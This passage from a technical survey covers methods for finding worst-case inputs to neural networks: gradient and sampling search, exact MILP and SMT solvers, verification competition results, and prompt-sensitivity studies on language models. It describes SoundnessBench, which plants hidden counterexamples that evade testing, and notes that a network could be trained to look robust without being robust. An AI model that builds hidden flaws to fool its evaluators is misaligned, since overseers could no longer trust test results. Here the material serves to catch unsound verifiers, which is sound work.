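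*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to defeat this kind of search, in order to catch verification programs that falsely claim a network is safe. Zhou, Shen and colleagues chose a random point near the edge of the allowed set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist the perturbations that gradient search had found in the previous 300 rounds of training. Across 26 small networks, 206 planted counterexamples survived both a search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

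Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how close the counterexamples are to the decision boundary. In one network with 25 inputs and a budget of 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026 in the maximum norm. A cube reaching that far in every direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed set. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, but random starts have practically no chance of hitting it, and the training has removed the gradients that might have led a search there. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a network, but someone who wants to hide a sensitive input could build one.

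### Search without gradients

Sampling needs only the network's outputs, so it also works when the weights are secret or the network contains steps without a useful gradient. Its simplest form tries random inputs and keeps the best.

Low-discrepancy sequences, such as the Sobol sequence, spread the points more evenly. In one dimension, the first 16 Sobol points are 1/16 apart, so at least one must land on the slope of the example network. Sixteen random points all miss it 19% of the time. But the number of points needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. A cube with side 1 contains 10ᵈ separate boxes with side 0.1, so hitting all of them takes at least 10ᵈ points.

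Sampling programs therefore also refine the best points they find. SobolBox first checks whether any Sobol point already violates the property. If none does, it picks the regions where the sampled outputs were highest or lowest. It refines these with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best points found so far, and with L-BFGS-B, a local method that uses slopes and an estimate of curvature. Finally, it looks for counterexamples near the resulting optima. *SOCRATES* (2020) similarly turns the property into a loss that falls as an input comes closer to violating it, and minimises that loss with L-BFGS-B.

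The number of samples needed varies greatly between similar networks. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) ran a gradient-free search 100 times on each of several ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and advise pilots how to avoid a collision. For the same safety property, one network took 36 samples and another took 69,740, and four of the 100 runs on the second network found no violation.

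In the competition, SobolBox's sampling beat gradient search on ACAS Xu and on the logic formulas. For the formulas, a counterexample has to set every input to exactly 0 or 1, and SobolBox has a mode that rounds its samples for such problems. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and a time limit of 20 seconds per problem, it found less than a third as many counterexamples as gradient search.

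Sampling cannot prove that no violation exists, but the 2025 version of SobolBox reported a property as satisfied if the range of outputs it had found contained no violation. Kaulen and colleagues count 55 wrong or unsupported answers from it that year, or 437 if they accept counterexamples that miss a violation by up to a millionth.

### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

CLEVER, a method from 2018, samples gradients to estimate how far an input is from the nearest class change. It does not look for a particular perturbation. Its steps are:

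1. Draw many batches of random points within a distance R of the input.
2. At each point, compute the size of the gradient of the class confidence, in the norm dual to that of the perturbation.
3. Keep the largest value from each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and take its upper end as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L.
5. Divide the class confidence at the input by L. The result, or R if that is smaller, is the estimated safe distance.

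The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of a batch converges to a limiting distribution as the batch grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper limit, and its shape depends on how the values thin out near that limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to extrapolate beyond the largest gradient in the sample. The theory fits a ReLU network only roughly, because the network has finitely many linear regions, so its gradient takes finitely many values.

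At x = 0.6 in the example network, with R = 0.2 and the score of class 0 fixed at 0.5, a quarter of the samples fall on the slope. Nearly every batch therefore has a maximum of 10, the true Lipschitz constant, so the estimated safe distance equals the guaranteed one, 0.05.

Now suppose the network rises from 0 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.5 instead. The slope there is 1,000, but only one sample in 400 falls on it, so 400 samples will all miss it 37% of the time. When that happens, every gradient is zero, fitting a curve to them cannot recover the slope, and CLEVER returns a safe distance of 0.2 even though the class changes only 0.1005 away. CLEVER's estimates of L were also too low on average in the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis.

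### Where to look first

Quickly screening the starting inputs can save a search a lot of work. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts its search from inputs for which the network's two highest scores are close. The method evaluates 1,000 random inputs and sets a threshold at the smallest gap it finds between the top two scores. It then draws new inputs until one has a gap below the threshold, raising the threshold by 10% whenever too many draws fail.

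Feng and colleagues used Reluplex, an early exact solver, to search for counterexamples near the chosen inputs. On three ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex found one near 92% of the chosen inputs and 24% of random ones. They also ran four gradient-based attacks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and the chosen inputs raised the success rate in every setting. The gain was largest for weak attacks. The success rate rose from 7% to 59% for a short attack with small steps, but only from 92% to 93% for one with more and larger steps.

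The rule mostly finds inputs that are easy to push across a decision boundary. It does not make the search around any one input more thorough, and a small difference between scores does not show how steeply they change. Dividing the class confidence by the size of its gradient gives a first estimate of the distance to a class change. At x = 0.47 in the example, the estimate is 0.2/10 = 0.02, which is exact. At x = 0.6, the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, although the true distance is 0.15.

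### Flat and misleading gradients

A search can stall because the network is flat at that point or because of the objective. With both logits of the example network multiplied by 100, the probability of class 1 at x = 0.49 rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, so a search that tries to raise the loss stops. A search that instead lowers the class confidence computed from the logits follows a slope of 1,000 and reaches class 0.

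Gradients can also be large but point the wrong way. Adding a zigzag that rises and falls by 0.01 within every 0.001 of x hardly changes the example network's output, but the zigzag has slopes of 20 and −20. On the steep part of f, the total slope is then 30 at half the inputs and −10 at the other half. A search with very small steps climbs to the nearest peak of the zigzag and stays there, having gained less than 0.02. A search that measures sensitivity by gradient size wrongly ranks almost every input as highly sensitive.

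Several checks can expose such failures:

- **Random sampling.** If random perturbations do more damage than the gradient search, the gradient search is failing. At x₀ = 0.35 with ε = 0.2, a gradient search from x₀ itself finds nothing, but ten random perturbations change the output with a probability of 99%.
- **A very large budget.** If the budget allows the search to reach every valid input, it should be able to produce every class the network ever predicts. A search that still finds no class change has failed.
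- **More effort.** If the result keeps improving with more steps and restarts, the earlier result was not close to the maximum. A result that stops improving is weaker evidence, because all the starts may have missed the same narrow region.
- **Different slopes.** The change in output between x − 0.01 and x + 0.01, divided by 0.02, is 10 on the steep part of the zigzag network, because the small rises and falls cancel.

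Smoothing the network can also restore a missing gradient. Softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, is a rounded version of ReLU with a positive slope everywhere. If softplus with β = 50 replaces ReLU in the example, the gradient at x = 0.35 becomes 0.75 instead of 0 and points towards the steep part. The search can choose its steps with the smoothed network and measure the output with the original, so any change it finds also occurs in the original network.

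None of these checks would reliably reveal the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

### Text and harmless changes to a prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token corresponds to a list of numbers, and a small gradient step on those numbers usually produces a list that matches no token. Text also has no obvious ε, so researchers may limit the number of edited characters, require a paraphrase with the same meaning, or change only the formatting. Limiting the number of edits doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, since changing one letter turns "now" into "not". It also doesn't limit how much the model's input changes. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) notes that nearly identical strings can split into quite different tokens.

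Most measurements therefore use a fixed list of harmless changes. Trying every change on the list identifies the most damaging one, and the damage it causes is a lower bound on the worst damage any harmless change can cause.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average across separators was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme outlier. Testing five of the 30 separators at random would miss the question mark 83% of the time.

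*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on newer models. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests with typos and spacing errors, padding such as extra quotation marks or line breaks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

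| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, were much less sensitive to padding than the two Llama models but about as sensitive to typos. Among six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

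Average accuracy can miss much of a model's sensitivity, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance in correctness into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to different versions of the same question. A question that a model gets right in every version adds nothing to the second part, and one it gets right in half of them adds the most. The second part made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because each prompt was run only once and some models can give different answers to an identical prompt.

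A search can also pick the worst wording separately for each question, which is closer to the worst-case problem for images. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst prompts, 45.5 points below its score with the best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the worst wording is often unpredictable. It may also differ between models. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), changing word forms in the prompt improved the summaries of Command R+ by 23.6% but made those of two smaller models about 16% worse.

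Some signals may still help decide which prompts to test first. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites earlier evidence that a model's answers are more stable under rewording when the model is more confident in them, which resembles Feng and colleagues' rule. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the model's internal activations for two versions of a prompt to derive an upper bound on the difference between their outputs, and finds that this bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of sensitivity.

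When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to the prompts for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change. The order also mattered, and the number of ordered combinations grows so quickly with the number of changes applied that trying them all soon becomes impractical.

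## Exact search with solvers around one input

A solver can prove that no perturbation within the budget does more damage than the best one found, even though the budget allows infinitely many inputs. This is possible because a ReLU network can be written as a set of linear equations plus one either-or choice per unit. General-purpose solvers for such problems long predate their use on neural networks, so the first step is to translate the network into a form they accept.

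### A network as a set of constraints

A ReLU unit receives a sum z and outputs y. Each z is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, which gives one linear equation per unit. An ℓ∞ budget of ε around the original input x₀ adds two linear inequalities per input coordinate, x₀ − ε ≤ x ≤ x₀ + ε. Only the relation y = ReLU(z) is nonlinear.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together and gives a solution if they can. In this form, a ReLU is a choice between two cases:

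(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0).

Suppose we want to know whether a change of up to 0.2 to x₀ = 0.35 can raise the example network's output above 0.5. We add the constraints 0.15 ≤ x ≤ 0.55 and f > 0.5. If all the constraints can hold together, the solver returns an input that changes the class, such as x = 0.5. Otherwise, no such input exists.

The other common form is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It needs limits l ≤ z ≤ u that hold for every allowed input, and a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For a unit with l < 0 < u, Tjeng and colleagues use

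y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a force y to be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The constraint y ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because y = 0 and z is never below l. If a = 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) force y to equal z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs of z and y that a ReLU can produce.

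A MILP solver can also optimise. For a network with one output, it can maximise and then minimise f within the budget. The larger of the two changes from f(x₀) is the worst case. To find the minimum adversarial distortion in the ℓ∞ norm, we add a variable t, require that no input value changes by more than t and that another class scores highest, and minimise t. Linear constraints can also express the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic, which requires a more general solver.

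### Branch and bound on the example network

Suppose we want the maximum of f for x between 0 and 1. The sum entering the first unit, x − 0.4, ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, and the sum entering the second, x − 0.5, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. With two units we could try every combination of on and off, but with thousands there would be too many.

Branch and bound first relaxes the problem by letting each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. Every output the network can produce still satisfies the constraints, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the true maximum.

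In the relaxed problem, the first unit's output y₁ can be as high as 0.6x, a straight line that lies above the ReLU between its two limits. The second unit's output has a negative coefficient in f, so the solver makes it as small as the constraints allow, which is ReLU(x − 0.5). The relaxed problem is therefore to maximise 6x − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5). Its maximum is 3, at x = 0.5, where a₁ is 0.5 and y₁ is 0.3 instead of the correct 0.1. Running the real network at x = 0.5 gives f = 1, so the true maximum is between 1 and 3.

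To close the gap, the solver splits the problem on the first unit.

| Problem | Added constraint | Maximum after relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 3 |
| First unit off | x ≤ 0.4, y₁ = 0 | 0 |
| First unit on | x ≥ 0.4, y₁ = x − 0.4 | 1 |

No input can give f a value above the larger of the two branch values, so the maximum of f is exactly 1. The solver never has to split on the second unit, because the relaxation already gives that unit's correct output.

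In a larger network, the solver keeps splitting. It drops a branch if its constraints contradict each other or if its upper bound is no higher than the best value found so far. A good input from a gradient search lets the solver drop branches earlier. Once every unit in a branch has a fixed state, the relaxation is exact, so the search must end. But each additional unit can double the number of branches, and the hardness results discussed later suggest that no method can avoid such growth in every case.

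### Tight bounds and fixed units

When the search stays close to one input, most units don't need to be split into on and off cases. For x₀ = 0.44 and ε = 0.02, the sum entering the first unit of the example is between 0.02 and 0.06, so that unit is always on, and the sum entering the second is between −0.08 and −0.04, so it is always off. The network therefore reduces to f = 10x − 4 in this range, and a single linear program finds the maximum of 0.6.

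Tight limits also help with the units that remain undecided. For x₀ = 0.35 and ε = 0.2, both units can switch. The relaxed maximum is 1.31 if the solver computes l and u for the inputs from 0.15 to 0.55, but still 3 if it keeps the limits for the whole range from 0 to 1. The true maximum is 1.

The fastest way to find the limits is interval arithmetic, which sets each input of a unit to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest or smallest. The limits are exact for the first layer but get looser in deeper layers, because interval arithmetic treats a unit's inputs as independent when they are not. Linear programs give tighter limits but take longer, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for units that could still be either on or off.

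They measured the effect of these choices on a network with 4,804 ReLU units that classifies handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Their program took 3.5 seconds per image on average. This rose to 7.8 seconds when they used linear programs for every unit, to 58 seconds when they computed the limits for all valid images, not just those near the given one, and to 77 minutes when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. In the example network, the same replacement only raises the relaxed maximum over the whole range from 3 to 3.5, but in a deep network each loose limit loosens the limits of the layers after it.

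The total number of units is a poor predictor of the time needed, as Tjeng and colleagues' results for four digit classifiers show.

| Network | ReLU units | Undecided units per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network, trained with a proven bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional network, trained with a proven bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional network, trained on gradient attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
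| One hidden layer, trained with another proven bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the search took almost 40 times as long on one as on the other. The network with the longer search has more undecided units, and the solver could rule out fewer wrong classes for it in advance. The solver can rule out a class if the highest score that class could reach is below the lowest score another class could reach.

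Setting a trained network's smallest weights to zero can also make the network easier to search. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the output layer's weights in the network with 500 units. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16% to 3%. The error rate on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

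### From yes-or-no answers to exact optima

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to ReLU networks. It first requires only y ≥ z and y ≥ 0 for each undecided unit and solves the resulting linear problem. If the solution violates some of the ReLUs, Reluplex either corrects the values of one of those units and continues, or splits the problem on that unit's state. This relaxation is looser than that of Tjeng and colleagues because the only upper bound on y is the fixed limit u. In the example, it would give an upper bound of 6 instead of 3 on the maximum of f.

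Reluplex's first users checked the ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance, which have 300 ReLU units each. Some checks took days, and some never finished. An early improvement was MIPVerify, a MILP program by Tjeng and colleagues that computed minimum distortions for small digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. Kaulen and colleagues report that by the 2025 verification competition, three programs could solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

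Reluplex determines only whether a condition can be met, for example whether f can exceed 2. The simplest way to find an optimum with such a solver is bisection, where each call tests the midpoint of the remaining range and rules out half of it. If the maximum of f is known to be between 0 and 6, narrowing it down to within 0.0001 takes 16 calls. Each call starts from scratch and may repeat branches that earlier calls explored, and calls that test values close to the true maximum tend to be the slowest.

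Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe how to avoid these repeated calls in *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*. A yes-or-no solver stops at the first input that violates the property. Their version records the value at that input, keeps searching, and drops every branch whose upper bound is lower than that value. They built this into Marabou, a solver based on Reluplex, and compared it with bisection and with MIPVerify. Each run had one processor and two hours. The table gives the number of problems solved.

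| Problem | Total | MIPVerify | Marabou, bisection | Marabou, optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation, handwritten digits | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| Smallest change to one input, ACAS Xu | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Largest output, ACAS Xu | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Largest output, aircraft position on a taxiway | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |

The built-in optimiser solved more problems than bisection in three of the four groups, but only half as many on the digits. Strong and colleagues leave the reason open. A likely reason is that bisection for the smallest perturbation starts in the middle of the range. If it finds a class change there, it never has to search larger perturbations, for which more units are undecided.

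Together, the three programs solved 522 of the 785 problems, although the largest network had only 800 ReLU units. The optima also showed that sensitivity can vary widely between inputs to the same network. For one digit classifier, a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough for one image to be classified as a "1", while another image needed a change of 0.048 per pixel to be classified as a "7".

### How close gradient attacks come to the exact answer

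An exact optimum lets researchers measure how far an attack's result was from the best possible. In *Ground-truth adversarial examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used bisection with a verifier to find adversarial examples with provably minimal distortion, and compared these distortions with those that approximate attacks had found.

Tjeng and colleagues made a similar comparison for fixed budgets, running projected gradient search and their exact solver on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They used four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist a different ℓ∞ budget. For these networks, the solver determined whether each image could be misclassified within the budget. The last column of the table gives the share of vulnerable images for which the gradient search succeeded, excluding images that the network misclassified before any change.

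| ε | Error without changes | Error under gradient search | Exact worst-case error | Share found by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The search mostly missed images whose minimum distortion was only slightly below ε. This makes sense, because only a small part of the allowed set then changes the class, and few starting points lead there. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that one could exploit this by training a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just within ε. The network would look robust under gradient search without being robust. SoundnessBench's hidden counterexamples later confirmed that such networks are possible.

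More restarts would probably have narrowed the gap. In the 2026 competition, plain gradient search found as many counterexamples on CIFAR-100 as the winning program did. But that comparison is weaker than the one on the digits, because it leaves out any counterexamples that both programs missed.

Strong and colleagues used three gradient-based methods to estimate the size of the largest output of the ACAS Xu and taxiway networks, and compared the estimates with the exact optima. L-BFGS came closest, ahead of projected gradient search and a single large gradient step. The estimates were often close to the exact values, but some were far too low. Each method had a median time under half a second.

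Fast methods that prove a lower limit on the minimum distortion, without searching for the exact value, can be even less accurate. Tjeng and colleagues found that even for small digit classifiers, the best limit these methods proved in the ℓ∞ norm was on average less than half of the true minimum. An attack and a fast bound can therefore leave a wide range of possible values, and only an exact search can find the true one.

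### What the verification competition shows about scale

The annual verification competition is the best guide to what exact solvers can handle today. In 2025, seven programs competed on 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems. All ran on rented cloud computers of equal cost, with a total time limit of six hours per set. A program solves a problem by finding a counterexample or proving that there is none.

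α,β-CROWN won and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. It proved that 1,493 properties hold and found counterexamples to the other 1,082. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 problems and PyRAT 2,092. The overall share is somewhat flattering, because 1,080 of the problems come from two tiny sentence classifiers. The table shows how much the winner's success varied.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
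|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Image classification (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

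The time limits were 20 seconds per sentence and about 100 seconds for ACAS Xu, the vision transformers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of difficulty here. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The two medium-sized image benchmarks exclude images that a simple bounding method could settle, so the solvers would have solved a larger share of a random sample of images.

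The best programs have mostly replaced general MILP solvers with methods that run on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues write that they are converging on branch and bound combined with linear bound propagation. This technique replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it and combines the lines into a single limit on the output. In the example network, 0.6x is an upper limit for the first unit. For the second, s·(x − 0.5) is a valid lower limit for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together they give

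f(x) ≤ 6x − 10s·(x − 0.5).

With s = 0 the highest value of this bound is 6, and with s = 1 it is 5. With s = 0.6 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 3 everywhere, the same as the linear program's. α,β-CROWN improves its bounds with gradient steps, which are much faster on a graphics processor than solving a linear program. For smaller networks, it also uses a MILP solver.

Proofs reported by competition programs are not always reliable. All 50 problems in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench have counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA reported 18 as proved. NNV, which uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees for large networks, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved, although α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. The two programs therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. Rounding differences between computers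 also cause disagreements about whether a counterexample is valid. The organisers hope to require proofs that other software can check, which would remove the need to trust the solver.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures for the 2026 competition similar to those of previous years. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers again ran every program on rented cloud computers, with settings that the programs' developers had chosen.

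### Reusing work between related searches

Finding the most sensitive of many inputs, or the smallest perturbation by bisection, requires solving many similar problems. Two 2026 papers try to reuse information the solver derived from one problem when solving the next.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse conflicts from one solver call to the next. A conflict is a combination of unit states that the solver has proved impossible. For example, a solver that checks whether f can exceed 0.5 within ε = 0.2 of x₀ = 0.35 may prove that this is impossible when the first unit is off. The conflict must also hold for ε = 0.1, because every input within 0.1 of x₀ is also within 0.2. A conflict may fail for a larger ε, so each call in a bisection can reuse the conflicts from all earlier calls with a larger ε, but not from those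 with a smaller one.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tried to find, to within 0.001, the distance from each of 1,000 handwritten digits to the nearest class change. The average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved in time rose from 160 to 185. The gain was larger when the solver divided difficult input regions into smaller ones, since each smaller region can reuse all the conflicts found for the larger one. On 491 problems from a controller for spacecraft docking, this cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. The method still failed on more than 80% of the digits, even though the network was small.

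Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, start a MILP solver from the search tree of a related problem it has already solved. The new search can begin with the old splits instead of discovering which units matter. The solver can also keep any cutting planes (extra constraints it derived earlier) that are still valid. Bosman and colleagues caution that old bounds and cutting planes may no longer hold if the budget grows or if the image or the network changes.

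The table gives average times for one of their three digit classifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Change from the solved problem | From scratch | With a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Different ε, both problems without a counterexample | 730 s | 83 s |
| Different ε, both problems with a counterexample | 142 s | 731 s |
| Different image | 1,635 s | 295 s |

When the earlier problem had no counterexample, warm starts also let the solver solve 170 problems that had timed out when it started from scratch. When both problems had counterexamples, warm starts slowed the solver down in 116 of 120 cases, probably because the old tree is of little use when one counterexample is enough to end the search.

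Bosman and colleagues used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that lacks the fast bounds and built-in attacks of the leading verification programs. Some of the work saved by warm starts may therefore be work that α,β-CROWN would not need to do anyway. They propose adding warm starts to α,β-CROWN and similar programs, which would show how much of the benefit remains.

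## Exact search over all inputs at once

A solver that searches around a given input proves nothing about other inputs. To find the worst input as well as the worst perturbation, a solver must treat both the input x and its perturbed version x′ as unknowns. The standard encoding includes two copies of the network's constraints, one for x and one for x′, and requires x′ to be within ε of x. The solver then maximises f(x′) − f(x). The constraints in each copy and those that enforce the ε limit have the same form as in a search around one input. Wang and colleagues credit this two-copy encoding to the paper that introduced Reluplex.

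### Joint activation patterns

Two copies of the example network have four ReLU units between them, so there are 16 joint activation patterns. With ε = 0.05, only seven of them can occur.

| Position of the two inputs | Joint patterns | Largest output difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the flat part below 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| One below 0.4, one on the slope | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both on the slope | 1 | 0.5 |
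| One on the slope, one above 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both in the flat part above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One below 0.4, one above 0.5 | 2 | impossible, more than 0.1 apart |
| None: a copy has its first unit off and its second on | 7 | impossible for any input |

The global maximum is therefore 0.5. For example, f rises from 0.2 at x = 0.42 to 0.7 at x′ = 0.47.

Two copies of a network with n ReLU units have 2n on-or-off choices, which squares the number of conceivable patterns. In practice, a bigger problem is that the solver can no longer fix many units as on or off in advance. In the example, both units can switch over the whole range from 0 to 1, although neither can within ε = 0.02 of x₀ = 0.44. Most useful units in a trained network can also switch over the full input range, because a unit that never switches contributes only a linear term or nothing.

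Searching over all inputs greatly reduces the size of network that exact methods can handle. Tjeng and colleagues could check networks with over 100,000 ReLUs around given images, but when Wang and colleagues allowed all inputs, their MILP solver failed to finish within 24 hours on a network with 64 hidden units.

### Interleaved twin-network encoding

A linear relaxation is much faster than an exact search, but relaxing the two copies separately loses most of the information about how they are related. In the example with ε = 0.05, the relaxed constraints allow the output to be as high as 3 at x′ = 0.5 and as low as −1.75 at x = 0.45. The resulting upper bound on the difference is 4.75, although the real output always lies between 0 and 1.

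Wang and colleagues therefore connect the copies at every unit, not only at the input and the output. For each unit, they add a variable Δz for the difference between the sums that enter it in the two copies, and a variable Δy for the difference between its two outputs. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δy always lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz is between l and u, with l below zero and u above, two straight lines enclose all the possible values:

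l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

In the example, Δz is the same for both units, namely d = x′ − x, and its limits are −0.05 and 0.05. The first unit's output can rise by at most 0.5(d + 0.05), and the second unit's output can fall by at most 0.5(0.05 − d). Each has a factor of 10, so the output difference is at most

5(d + 0.05) + 5(0.05 − d) = 0.5.

The terms in d cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum without any branching. The bound is not exact in general. For Wang and colleagues' own small network, the interleaved relaxation gave a bound 38% too high.

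For larger networks, they cut the network into pieces a few layers deep and work forwards. The ranges of values and differences at the output of one piece become the input limits for the next. They also leave some units unrelaxed, namely those where the straight lines are loosest. The solver still has to branch on these units, but there are far fewer of them than if no units were relaxed.

This method is fast, but it returns only an upper bound. The solution of the relaxed problem may be a pair of inputs whose real outputs hardly differ, so the method does not find a sensitive input. To get a lower bound, Wang and colleagues ran projected gradient search from every example in a data set. The table shows their results for networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars, with ε = 0.001, and for one output of a digit classifier, with ε = 2/255.

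| Network | Hidden units | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Interleaved relaxation | Largest output change | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.058 | 0.066 |
| Fuel | 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Fuel | 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Fuel | 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.045 | 0.073 |
| Digits | 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

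On the small networks, the bound was 13% to 40% too high. On the largest network, it was almost three times the largest change found by gradient search. It is unclear whether the bound is loose or the search missed a larger change, especially since the search started only from real images.

A loose bound can still be good enough. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another car and uses a network to estimate the distance from a camera image. If the disturbance is at most 2/255 per pixel, the estimate can change by no more than 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, which is below the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate. The 0.0730 is the weak point, because it is the largest error in a data set and not a proven limit. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with gradient attacks of 2/255 per pixel, the total error never exceeded 0.14. With attacks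 five times as large, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### A confidence threshold for classifiers

A limit on the output difference does not show whether the class can change. Requiring that no perturbation within the budget change the class of any input would rule out every useful classifier, because some inputs lie right beside a decision boundary. In the example with ε = 0.02, the inputs 0.44 and 0.46 violate this requirement.

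In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen require robustness only for inputs that the network classifies confidently. They call a classifier δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed perturbation changes the class of any input whose confidence in that class is at least δ. They look for the smallest δ for which this is true.

MILP solvers cannot handle a condition that has to hold for every input in a continuous range. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen therefore turn the problem round and search for the most confident input that a perturbation can flip:

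maximise δ subject to C(x) ≥ δ and C(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is an allowed perturbation of x.

Here C is the confidence in the chosen class. The smallest safe threshold exceeds this maximum by at most the computer's numerical precision.

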